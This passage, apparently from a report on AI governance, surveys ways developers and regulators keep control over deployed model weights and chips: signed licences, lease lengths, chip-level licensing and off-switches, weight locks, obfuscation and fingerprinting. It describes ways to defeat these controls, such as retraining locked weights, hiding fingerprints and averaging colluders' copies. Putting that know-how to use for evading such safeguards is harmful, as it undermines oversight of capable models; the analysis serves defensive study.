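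Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, and 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders in a Gartner survey suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The evidence is weaker support for the claim that restrictions make the world less safe overall, because neither figure measures how many people the restrictions deterred. Gomes makes only a conditional claim, and accepts that access limits can reduce real risks in some cases.

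He proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only as registered copies, and hardware would regularly report its compliance or lose some of its abilities. He says these rules do not restrict how anyone deploys a model. In his table of threats, he assigns output filters and limits on use to software, and he adds institutions and legal liability because no single layer covers everything. Rules in the chip therefore have the same difficulty controlling the purpose of use as rules in the hospital's image.

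Hardware rules also depend on who holds readable weights. Gomes concedes that older chips without these controls will stay in service for years. If the hospital has only encrypted weights, it cannot run them on an old chip, because the broker will not send the key there. If it has downloaded readable weights, it can run them without any rules on any old chip that is powerful enough. Hardware rules are therefore easier to enforce on models whose developers keep the key than on the open-weight models Gomes wants to protect.

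Gomes considers government misuse of such controls a serious danger. A state could use them to watch legitimate research or cripple a rival's companies, and even an allied country may hesitate to buy chips that a foreign power can switch off. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown, record every enforcement action for independent audit, and make the rules lapse unless renewed. Shared approval would protect a hospital from losing its model over a trade dispute it had no part in, but it would slow down a developer trying to cut off a hospital that had broken its licence.

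## Signing keys, expiring licences and withdrawal

Once the hospital's server receives a decryption key, it can read the weights, and the developer can't remotely revoke that ability. With a signing key, the developer keeps the key and gives the hospital only signatures. Every new program, update or licence needs another signature, so if the server refuses anything unsigned, the developer can keep control over what it accepts for as long as the hospital uses the model.

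### What a signature can enforce

The developer first puts its public key into the sealed software on the hospital's server. The key need not be secret, but the hospital must be unable to replace it with its own, or the server would accept anything the hospital signed. The server then uses this key to check the signature on each serving program before loading it, each update before installing it, and each licence before letting the model run.

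A signature enforces nothing unless something checks it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes signing mainly as a protection for the recipient. A customer who downloads a model decides which signers to trust, then checks that one of them produced the files and that nobody has changed them since. A hospital worried about tampered downloads has a reason to run that check, but not to run one that might stop its own model. If it holds readable weights, it can load them into a program that doesn't check for a licence. Signed licences therefore restrict the hospital only if the developer combines them with encrypted weights and a sealed environment, or if the chip itself requires a licence.

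A model consists of many files, including weights and settings. CoSAI recommends listing a digest of every file in one manifest and signing the manifest. This also helps a developer enforce conditions. If the developer signed each file separately, a technician could combine this month's weights with last year's looser filter settings, and every signature would still be valid.

A developer would be unwise to use one signing key for everything. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a root key that lasts for years, keys for each family of models that last for months, and keys for signing a model's answers that last for days or weeks. Each level signs the keys below it. The proposal is an individual's internet draft and has no official standing. It concerns proof of where answers came from, but the same division would suit licences. The developer could lock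 the root key away and sign monthly licences with a lower-level key, which it could replace if somebody stole it.

The hospital's server would then have to receive notice that the old key was no longer valid. In Sharif's scheme, the provider removes a compromised key from a published list and posts a signed notice. After a routine replacement, the old key stays on the list for a recommended 30 days so that people can still check recent answers. A server with no outside connection receives neither the list nor the notice.

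### A licence, field by field

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a licence for AI chips that a government regulator would sign. The licence identifies the chip, states how many clock cycles the chip may run and includes a licence number. A developer licensing a model would also want to include the model's name and an expiry date. The hospital's licence for one of its eight servers might look like this.

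| Field | Example | What the server compares it with | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Server 3 | An identity number fixed in the hardware | One licence unlocks every server, including the insurer's |
| Model | Digest of the clinical model | Digest of the weights on the server | A licence for a cheap model unlocks an expensive one |
| Permitted amount | 12,500 summaries | A protected counter | The hospital runs its whole archive in a month |
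| Expiry | 31 January | A protected clock | The hospital saves the licence and uses it after a cut-off |
| Serial number | 17 | The highest number used so far, 16 | The hospital uses the same licence every month |
| Signature | Made with the developer's signing key | The public key in the sealed software | The hospital writes its own licences |

Adapted to this licence, the check in Petrie's design runs as follows:

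1. When the server starts, or when an allowance runs out, it looks for a stored licence.
2. It verifies the signature.
3. It confirms that the device and model match, that the serial number is higher than 16, that the date has not passed and that the amount makes sense. A negative allowance, for example, fails.
4. It records number 17 as used.
5. It adds 12,500 to the allowance and starts the model.
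6. It subtracts one for each summary. At zero it stops the model and returns to the first step.

The server has to record a licence's number before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first, a technician could cut the power before it recorded the number, then present the same licence again.

This protection also inconveniences an honest hospital. In Petrie's basic design, a chip loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power. If server 3 restarted after 2,000 summaries, the hospital would lose the other 10,500 and have to request a new licence. Keeping the unused allowance through a restart requires memory that the server can update but the hospital can't.

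A licence can also contain the decryption key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a token that ties the key to one device's secure hardware, much as Tessera does. As described, the token has no expiry date either.

### Clocks and counters that nobody can turn back

The expiry date and the serial number work only if technicians cannot turn back the server's clock or restore an old record of used licences. A server with a network connection can get a signed timestamp from the developer, with a nonce to prevent replay. A server without one needs a battery-backed clock inside the protected hardware that keeps running when the server is off. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that an attacker may try to slow such a clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the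 power supply. They suggest that the device could delete its licensing keys if its sensors detect abnormal conditions.

To use serial numbers, the device needs a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value without power. Ordinary flash memory wears out if a device rewrites it constantly, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving a fast-moving count about once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. For infrequent events such as new licences, the device could permanently burn one microscopic fuse each time. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. With 100 of them, a chip could accept weekly licences for less than two years or monthly licences for more than eight, so the hardware may limit how short each licence can be.

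The device can avoid keeping a record by generating a new nonce at every start and accepting only a licence that contains it, but the hospital then has to contact the developer each time a server restarts.

A licence measured in clock cycles does not expire on a set date. The example licence in Petrie's design allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days, but a chip left switched off with an unused licence could still start years later. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, the regulator demand attestation that the owner has used its earlier ones. A protected clock would address the problem directly by letting the chip reject a licence after a set date.

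Air-gapped sites make this harder because the developer cannot send the time, a revocation or a new licence over a network. Somebody has to carry requests out and licences in, though Petrie thinks the owner of air-gapped chips could simply email their device numbers to the regulator. A defence ministry is unlikely to want a courier every week, so it will ask for long licences or for many at once. A ministry that holds twelve consecutive monthly licences can run the model for a year after the developer decides to stop supplying it.

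The clock at an air-gapped site has to keep time without outside correction. An error of two seconds a day hardly matters, because it adds up to only a minute a month. But if someone deliberately stops the clock, the licence never expires unless it also has a limit on quantity. A developer supplying such a site therefore has good reason to use both a clock and a counter, and to protect each separately.

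### How long a withdrawn model keeps running

Suppose the developer learns mid-month that the hospital has been using the model to rank job applicants. Even if the key broker now refuses the hospital, server 3 still has the decryption key in memory and, without a lease, may run for months before it restarts.

The developer could send an order to erase the key, but the hospital controls the network and could block the message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses the same problem for chips that are in unknown places and may have no connection. It makes "off" the default, so a chip keeps working only while new licences arrive. If the hospital holds its key on a similar lease, the developer can withdraw access by not renewing it, and a hospital that blocks the developer's messages will lose access when the lease expires.

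The length of the lease determines how long withdrawal takes. If a violation is discovered at a random point in a 30-day lease, the model keeps running for 15 days on average and 30 at most. A shorter lease reduces the delay but requires more renewals, any of which can fail. The table assumes that one renewal in a thousand fails badly enough to stop the model.

| Lease | Average delay before the model stops | Longest delay | Renewals a year | Expected accidental stoppages a year |
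|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 8,760 | 8.8 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 365 | 0.37 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | About 12 | 0.012 |
| 1 year | About 6 months | 1 year | 1 | 0.001 |

The failure rate is invented, and the real rate would vary, since a server that starts renewing before its old licence expires can keep trying. But leaving time for retries also lengthens the delay between discovering a violation and ending access. If the developer delivers each 30-day licence a week early and discovers the violation during that week, the hospital already has the next licence. Early delivery raises the average delay from 15 days to 22, and the longest from 30 days to 37.

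A rough calculation shows how to balance the two risks. Let L be the length of the lease in days, m the number of violations discovered each year, c the harm from each further day of forbidden use, f the chance that a renewal fails, and K the harm from the resulting stoppage. The yearly cost is:

m·c·L/2 + 365·f·K/L

The first term grows with the length of the lease and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when:

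L = √(730·f·K/(m·c))

If a stoppage does ten times as much harm as a day of forbidden use, one renewal in a thousand fails, and a violation is discovered once in ten years, the best lease length is about eight and a half days. If violations are a hundred times rarer, it is about 85 days. The developer and the hospital will disagree about these numbers, because the hospital suffers from stoppages while the forbidden use mostly harms other people, such as job applicants. A hospital that uses the model in emergency care would reasonably insist on a longer lease than the developer wants.

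They could also make a lapse less severe. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has proposed chips that fall to 1 per cent of their performance when a licence expires. At that rate, the hospital could still produce about 1,000 summaries a month, perhaps enough for its most urgent patients. It could also still easily rank applicants for a few nursing posts, so this kind of throttling works much better against large-scale than small-scale misuse.

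If the developer went bankrupt or lost its signing key, the model would stop when the hospital's lease ended. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places and planning other ways to deliver licences during a network failure, such as satellite links or couriers. The hospital could also ask an independent custodian to hold a few emergency licences, so that a dishonest hospital would have to deceive the custodian to use them after a cut-off.

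### Apple's revocations in January 2019

Apple's dispute with Facebook and Google shows what can happen when a company withdraws a certificate that many programs depend on. Apple's enterprise certificates let companies install their own apps on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. An iPhone opens such an app only if the certificate used to sign it is valid. Apple's terms restricted these apps to a company's own staff.

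On 29 January 2019, the news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook had used its certificate to distribute a data-collecting app called Facebook Research to members of the public. Facebook paid users aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install it. Apple revoked the certificate the next day. TechCrunch then reported that Google had distributed an app called Screenwise Meter in a similar way. Google disabled that app on iPhones and apologised, but Apple revoked Google's certificate on 31 January.

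Apple's revocations mostly disabled apps that had not broken its rule. Facebook's employees lost test versions of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, along with an app for staff transport. Google's employees lost test versions of Maps, Gmail and Hangouts, along with apps for shuttle buses and the company cafés. The Facebook and Google apps that the public had downloaded from the App Store kept working because they carried different signatures. Apple restored both companies' access on 31 January, about a day after Facebook lost it and within hours of Google losing it.

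Apple had complete control over the certificates, but as far as the public record shows, it acted because journalists had found the violation. A phone could check that Facebook had signed the app but not whether the phone's owner worked for Facebook, so the signature was valid on a teenager's phone as well as an engineer's.

Apple's revocation also disabled permitted apps, because one certificate covered them all. If Apple had required a separate certificate for each app, it could have revoked only those of the offending apps. A developer could similarly license each of the hospital's eight servers separately and suspend only the one that the personnel department used, if it could identify that server. But the broad revocation put more pressure on Facebook and Google, because their engineers could not test their products until Apple restored their access.

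Restoring access quickly limited that pressure. In the earlier model of withdrawal as a penalty, the hospital loses access permanently. If it instead regains access after one period and the other numbers stay the same, the largest temptation the threat can deter falls from 9 to 0.9. Apple's revocations still stopped both apps, and the companies' wish to avoid bad publicity may have mattered as much as the lost day of work. The revocations could not recover data the apps had already collected.

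### Licences built into AI chips

A chip can require a licence whatever model it runs. RAND and others proposed this in 2024 under the name offline licensing, mainly to help governments enforce export controls. A smuggled chip would soon stop working because its new owner couldn't get another licence. A regulator would usually hold the signing key, so a model developer would benefit only indirectly. A hospital with such chips might need one licence for its hardware and another for its model, and couldn't run the model if either lapsed.

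O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter that records how much the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops it when the allowance runs out. RAND's list of things to meter includes arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data exchanged with other chips, energy and clock cycles. Traffic between chips can help reveal a large training run across many chips. Petrie prefers clock cycles, because every AI chip can count them and a chip with several clocks can compare the clocks to detect tampering. Cycle counts don't reveal what kind of work the chip has been doing, only how long it has been working.

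*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licensing computation more directly, by giving each chip a budget of arithmetic operations so that nobody could complete a very large training run without renewing it. Authorities would decide on renewals based on current risks, the owner's legal status and its compliance with safety rules. They could impose a general halt by refusing all renewals. The chip could check only whether its licence was valid, so the authorities would have to learn about compliance in some other way.

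#### From firmware to thousands of switches

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year by changing their firmware. The chip would need secure boot, which rejects firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, and rollback protection, which rejects old versions. Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 has both. However, if the manufacturer signed a release with a flaw in the licence check, owners could exploit the flaw indefinitely on any chip they had not updated to a later version.

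Firmware also gives a physical attacker a single target. Petrie's later off-switch design would instead scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as addition or directing data, and stops when its own allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. Before adding to it, the block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number.

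An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks store only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to repair a broken connection. The paper analyses possible attacks on the design but reports no tests on a manufactured chip.

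#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the FlexHEG design on which Gomes relies. The design adds a guarantee processor that handles all data and instructions going to and from the AI chip, so it can apply rules about particular kinds of computation. For example, it could require a current licence only for work above a certain size. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and can also blow fuses that ruin the AI chip.

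The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update, for instance every three months, and block the AI chip if none arrived. Each update could bring new rules, so a hospital that accepted such a chip would be agreeing to rules that nobody had written yet. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write them, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments acting together. They also want the design to be open source so all parties can inspect it.

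A model developer could use the guarantee processor to encrypt weights so that only specified devices could decrypt them, and only with the required safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a country leading in AI could use this to give another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a model. The recipient could not copy or alter the model, and the supplier could not withdraw it. A customer that feared a cut-off might accept strict safeguards in return for irrevocable access, but the supplier could no longer threaten withdrawal to deter violations that the safeguards did not prevent.

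#### What exists and what is missing

Many of the necessary parts exist separately, though engineers designed them for other purposes. The table draws on accounts by Petrie, O'Gara and colleagues, and Ansari.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against altered firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection on the H100 | Confirmation that the chip has room to record used licences |
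| Meter | Performance counters for finding faults and improving speed | Counters that the owner cannot reset |
| Licence | Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock features of a chip | Proof that a licence check can withstand an owner with physical access |
| Throttle | Secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with false firmware | A throttle that has withstood serious attempts to bypass it |
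| Shared control by several governments | Proposals | A prototype |

Intel On Demand shows that customers will buy chips with features locked by licence. It is weaker evidence that the locks are secure, because an ordinary business has little reason to attack its own processors to avoid a fee. A state that has lost access to advanced chips may be willing to spend far more on breaking the locks.

Ansari judges that chip-level metering and off-switches still need research. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full mechanism, and that it would then take four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, licensing would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034. Every unlicensed chip sold in the meantime adds to the number that people can use without permission.

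Petrie and colleagues are more optimistic and are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they accept that early versions may compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. The second part of their study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers retrofitting existing hardware and changing its firmware or software, as well as building the functions into new chips. Retrofitting might make the design available sooner.

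Ansari argues for hardware that reliably shows evidence of tampering, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on detecting violations. Even if it can be broken, such hardware could be enough for a hospital, which has a reputation and a contract to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal. Such hardware offers little protection against a government that doesn't mind being caught. Ansari shares Gomes's concern about foreign control and considers remote shutdown politically speculative.

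In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, these may include export certificates and periodic checks of a chip's location. CSIS links the bill to smuggling and cites analysts' estimates that more than a million of NVIDIA's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets. A location check could reveal that a chip had moved to a forbidden country, but the exporter would still need something like an expiring licence to stop it from working there.

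## Locks and fingerprints built into the weights

If somebody gets a readable copy of the weights out of sealed hardware, the copy will run on any suitable machine, with no key broker or licence check. Some researchers therefore try to build the restriction into the weights, so that every copy carries it. A model lock is a change to the weights that makes the model perform poorly unless the user supplies a secret. A fingerprint leaves the model working but gives each customer's copy a hidden trait, which the developer can test for if a copy turns up elsewhere.

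### Removing the weights that matter most

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, present a lock called ADALOC. It relies on the finding that a small share of a network's weights does most of the work. The developer takes those weights out and uses them as the key:

1. In each layer, it adds up the absolute sizes of each neuron's weights. A neuron with weights of 0.9, −1.2 and 0.8 scores 2.9.
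2. It selects the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores.
3. It records the positions and values of their weights. This list is the key.
4. It sets those weights to zero and distributes the result, which is the locked model.
5. An authorised user writes the recorded values back into their positions, which restores the original model.

Only the values are secret, because anyone with the locked model can find their positions by looking for the zeros. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the key would contain about 400 million values and take up 800 megabytes at two bytes each, whereas a typical encryption key takes up 32 bytes. Wang and colleagues say that protected environments such as ARM's TrustZone typically offer about 10 megabytes of secure memory, so this key would not fit in one.

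Developers often fine-tune a model after delivering it, and this can undo a lock, because training the model on a new task also repairs the damage the lock did. With ADALOC, the developer trains only the weights in the key and freezes the other 95 per cent. A hospital that already has the model needs only the new values for the key. The key's positions never change, and the developer doesn't have to lock the model again. But the old values still restore the old model, so the developer cannot disable the version the hospital already has by withholding updates.

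In the main test, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-152, an image classifier, on handwritten digits, locked it, and then adapted it to three other sets of pictures. They also tried to repair the locked model by fine-tuning it with up to 20 per cent of the relevant data. The table gives the model's accuracy, along with that of models with three earlier locks after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Pictures | ADALOC with key | ADALOC without key | ADALOC after repair attempt | Random guessing | Earlier locks without key |
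|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 classes | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 10% | 82–90% |
| Objects, 10 classes | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% | 10% | 80–93% |
| Objects, 100 classes | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1% | 76–87% |

The earlier locks had almost no effect after an update, while ADALOC still kept unauthorised users' accuracy no better than guessing. But authorised users sometimes lose accuracy too. On a set of tweets, the language model DeBERTa reached 66.2 per cent accuracy when Wang and colleagues trained only the key, compared with 74.5 per cent after full fine-tuning.

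Wang and colleagues ran only one attack, fine-tuning. For several others, including distillation, they rely on an analysis of an earlier lock, and they leave open attacks that exploit the rule for choosing the key. One such attack seems fairly obvious. An attacker with plenty of data could replace the zeros in the locked model with small random numbers and train those weights. The zeros show which 5 per cent of the weights to train, and ADALOC's own updates show that training 5 per cent can be enough to learn a new task. They cite an estimate that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but an attacker needs only values that work, which may be much easier to find than the original ones.

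They also tested only classifiers, which sort pictures or text into categories. They acknowledge that abilities may be more spread out in models that generate text, which could make the key less stable.

### Repairing a locked model

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, lock generative models in a similar way. They split each table of weights W into two parts:

W = W̃ + L

L is a simple approximation of W that captures its strongest patterns, and W̃ is what remains. The developer distributes W̃ and moves L into the small adapters that fit the model to particular tasks. It then removes part of each adapter and keeps it in secure hardware as the key. Without the key, the locked GPT-2, an early language model, answered a prompt about a video game with a string of quotation marks and the letter "a". With the key, its results matched the original model's almost exactly, and the extra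 computation was under 1 per cent.

Ahn and colleagues then tried to repair a locked image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by retraining it. They compared their lock with NNSplitter, one of the earlier locks that Wang and colleagues tested. The scores below measure how well the pictures match their descriptions. The unlocked model scores 0.267.

| Examples used for retraining | NNSplitter | LoREnc |
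|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 |

By this measure, a thousand examples completely undid NNSplitter. LoREnc was more resistant, but 100,000 examples recovered about three quarters of the lost score. Ahn and colleagues say their lock "consistently prevents meaningful" recovery, which seems overstated. They claim practical resistance to such attacks but no cryptographic guarantee.

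Encrypted weights don't have this weakness. Without the decryption key they look like random numbers, so training them further is no better than starting from scratch. A locked model still contains most of what the developer paid to train, so an attacker only has to replace the rest.

The hospital, as an authorised user, doesn't need to repair anything. Once it has written the key's values into ordinary memory, it can copy the complete working model, as it could with CryptoTensors. With either method, a developer that distrusts the hospital therefore needs a trusted execution environment. A lock could reduce how much of the model has to run inside that environment, because the hospital could run the key's 5 per cent there and the rest on ordinary chips. But the hospital would then see the numbers passing in and out of the protected part and might be able to work out the hidden weights, as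 in the attack on PKUS described earlier.

Another kind of lock leaves the model usable but makes it harder to train further. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) proposes replacing parts of a model with components that use more memory and computation during training and make training less stable. This could help enforce a ban on fine-tuning when the deployer can read the weights. The lock hinders all fine-tuning, so a hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own clinical notes would face the same added difficulty as one that wanted to remove the model's refusals.

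### Open, monetizable and loyal models

Cheng and colleagues' OML proposal describes an ideal lock, which would make a model open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model and run it locally, its owner could charge for each use, and it would give useful answers only to requests the owner had authorised.

In the ideal design, the hospital computes a digest h(x) of each request x and sends it to the developer. If the developer approves, it returns a permission pₓ, which it makes from the digest with its secret key. Let M(x) be the original model's answer and M′(x, p) the protected model's answer to the same request with permission p. If d measures how much two answers differ, the protected model should meet three conditions:

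- With a valid permission, d(M′(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε₁, so the answer is nearly as good as the original.
- With an invalid permission, d(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁, so the answer is much worse.
- The protected model takes at most 1 + ε₃ times as long as the original.

The developer could count requests and refuse them without reading any. With a plain digest, the developer could still check a guess at a short prompt by computing the guess's digest and comparing the two. The hospital could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each digest.

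An ordinary program wrapped around the model could check the permission, but the hospital could delete the check. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would cost as much as training a new model. They compare five approaches.

| Approach | How it restricts use | Cost in speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Scrambles the program and scatters checks through it | Almost none | No proof of security; a skilled attacker may find the checks |
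| Trusted execution environment | Checks permission before decrypting the weights in protected memory | Moderate | Relies on the chip maker and on defences against side channels |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted data and leaves the owner to decrypt the answer | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Too slow for large language models |
| Mixture of methods | Gives a small essential part the strongest protection and obfuscates the rest | Depends on the size of that part | Combines the weaknesses of its components |
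| Fingerprints | Detect unauthorised use through secret test questions | Almost none | Work only after the violation |

The homomorphic version also has a privacy problem. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, only the owner can decrypt the answers, so the developer could read every summary it released to the hospital. The approach they built, OML 1.0, uses fingerprints. It offers what they call "next-day security" instead of blocking unauthorised use in advance.

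### The limits of hiding a program

Obfuscation would suit many developers best, because it needs no special hardware and slows the model only slightly. An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into a virtual black box, so that someone with the code could learn no more from it than they could by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Roughly speaking, the paper constructed programs that reveal a secret when they receive their own code as input. Anyone with a copy, however scrambled, can get the secret by feeding the copy to itself, which someone who can only send queries can't do because they don't have the code.

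The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but it leaves open whether particular programs, such as language models, can be protected this way.

A weaker kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation, may be enough. It scrambles programs so that if two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. Cheng and colleagues state a theorem that a secure OML model is possible if this kind of obfuscation exists for the type of model in question and nobody can forge permissions. Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve such obfuscation, but they are far too slow for a large language model.

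Even perfect obfuscation cannot hide the information in a model's answers. Cheng and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, someone with enough authorised answers can train an imitation of the model. The number of answers that suffices grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error in the imitation, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. A developer with an unbreakable lock would therefore still need to limit how many answers each customer gets.

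Quantum copy protection would store a program in a quantum state rather than in ordinary bits, because the laws of physics prevent anyone from perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. It is not an option today because no existing quantum computer could store and run a large language model.

### Planting and checking a fingerprint

A fingerprint usually consists of a secret question and an unusual answer. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, plant one as follows:

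1. A language model writes an ordinary-looking question or phrase, such as "The best thing to bring to a picnic is".
2. The model to be marked ranks every possible next word by probability. The likeliest words, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, might include "food" and "blankets".
3. The developer skips those and picks one of the next three at random, perhaps "lemons".
4. It fine-tunes the model to give that answer. To preserve the model's other abilities, it mixes in text from the original model and keeps averaging the new weights with the old ones.

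To check a suspect model, the developer asks it the question and sees whether it answers "lemons". An ordinary question is harder for a thief to filter out than a string of random characters, and a sensible but uncommon answer disturbs the model less than a random word would. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without a significant loss of performance. Earlier methods either could add a few hundred at most before performance suffered or used questions that were easy to filter out.

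A developer needs many fingerprints partly because each check may use one up. If the developer has to reveal the question to prove its claim, everyone else with a stolen copy can block that question. Many fingerprints also survive further training. A model with 1,024 fingerprints still gave 77 per cent of the secret answers after Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions, and one with 8,192 still gave over 60 per cent.

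A partial match can still be strong evidence. Since the developer chose each answer at random from three words, an unrelated model should give the chosen one at most a third of the time. If the developer asks M questions and claims the model when more than m answers match, the probability of a false claim is at most:

exp(−(2/M)·(m − M/3)²)

With 300 questions and a threshold of 150 matches, that probability is less than one in ten million. If 60 per cent of the fingerprints survive, a stolen copy should give about 180 matches, well above the threshold.

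These results assume that whoever runs the stolen model isn't trying to hide the fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten published schemes against a host that was trying to hide them. The host evaded every check in eight schemes, including the picnic-style one, and 94 and 65 per cent of checks in the other two, while keeping the model useful.

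OML 1.0 uses fingerprints to enforce payment. Companies that host the model must report each use and put down a deposit. Inspectors pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the right answer but the company did not report the request, the company loses its deposit. A company that fails to report a fraction *a* of its requests escapes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. If it hides 5 per cent of requests, 60 tests will catch it about 95 per cent of the time. This works for a public service, but inspectors could not pose as customers of a model that only hospital staff can use.

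### Customers who combine their copies

To trace a leak, the developer has to mark each customer's copy differently. Suppose it gives three hospitals entirely separate sets of fingerprints. If the hospitals pool their copies, they can send every question to all three models and compare the answers. When one model outputs "lemons" and the others output "food", the hospitals can use the majority answer or refuse to answer.

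Nasery and colleagues counter this by assigning fingerprints to copies at random, so that the sets overlap. In their test with 2,048 copies, each fingerprint had a 24.3 per cent chance of going into any given copy. The developer queries the suspect model and, for each fingerprint found, gives a point to every copy that contains it. The copy with the most points was probably involved in the leak. With more than 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 per copy, this method almost always identified at least one of three colluders.

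This is because all three colluders' copies share some fingerprints, on average about 29 of the 2,048 (2,048 × 0.243³). All three models give the same secret answers to those questions, so comparing answers doesn't expose them. Each colluder's copy scores 29 points from those 29 fingerprints, while an innocent hospital's copy scores about seven.

Larger groups of colluders are much harder to catch. Nasery and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of fingerprints proportional to 2ᴷ·Kᴷ⁺¹ for K colluders, so four colluders require about 25 times as many as three. They consider large groups unlikely because running K models for every request costs K times as much. But colluders can instead average the weights of their copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several organisations train together, found that averaging two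 copies damaged the marks more than any other change it tested, while the model stayed accurate.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, designed their marks with averaging in mind. Mixture-of-experts models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Each customer gets a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values. The developer trains 64 small weight changes once, one for each value in each position, then adds the 16 that match a customer's code to that customer's copy. This allows about 4.3 billion codes without further training. When a secret phrase appears in a prompt, the router picks an unusual expert, which reveals one symbol.

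In tests on five models, Liu and colleagues report tracing copies with up to 100 per cent accuracy when they had the weights, and at least 98.8 per cent when they could only send queries. They say their codes can also identify customers who average their copies together, up to a group size that depends on the code's length and the number of customers.

A developer could also try to make collusion pointless. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to mark image generators so that a model merged from several customers' copies doesn't work. Colluders could still run their copies side by side.

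### What a match proves

The developer needs a suspect model to test before it can trace anything. If the hospital gives its copy to the affiliated insurer, and the insurer runs it only on an internal network, the developer may never learn that the copy exists. If the insurer offers a public service based on the model, the developer can query the model as any other customer could.

A match then shows whose copy leaked, but not who leaked it. A thief may have stolen a backup from an honest hospital. The developer knows every customer's fingerprints, so it could also recreate the hospital's copy and leak that. To guard against this, a hospital could ask for an independent custodian to mark the copies and record who received each one. If the hospital only ever had encrypted weights, a match would at least suggest that somebody had broken the protection on its servers or obtained the decryption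 key.

In the earlier model of withdrawal as a penalty, fingerprints raise the probability p that the developer discovers a leak, which strengthens the threat of cutting off updates or keeping a deposit. But they don't reveal violations that involve no leak. If the personnel department ranks job applicants with the hospital's own copy, no copy has leaked, so the developer has no suspect model to test.

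## How copies escape and what control remains

If the hospital's marked copy of the weights appears on a public website, the developer can no longer decide who runs that version of the model. The developer may lose less control if only a key leaks, or if a rival trains an imitation on the model's answers.

### A recipient passes the file on

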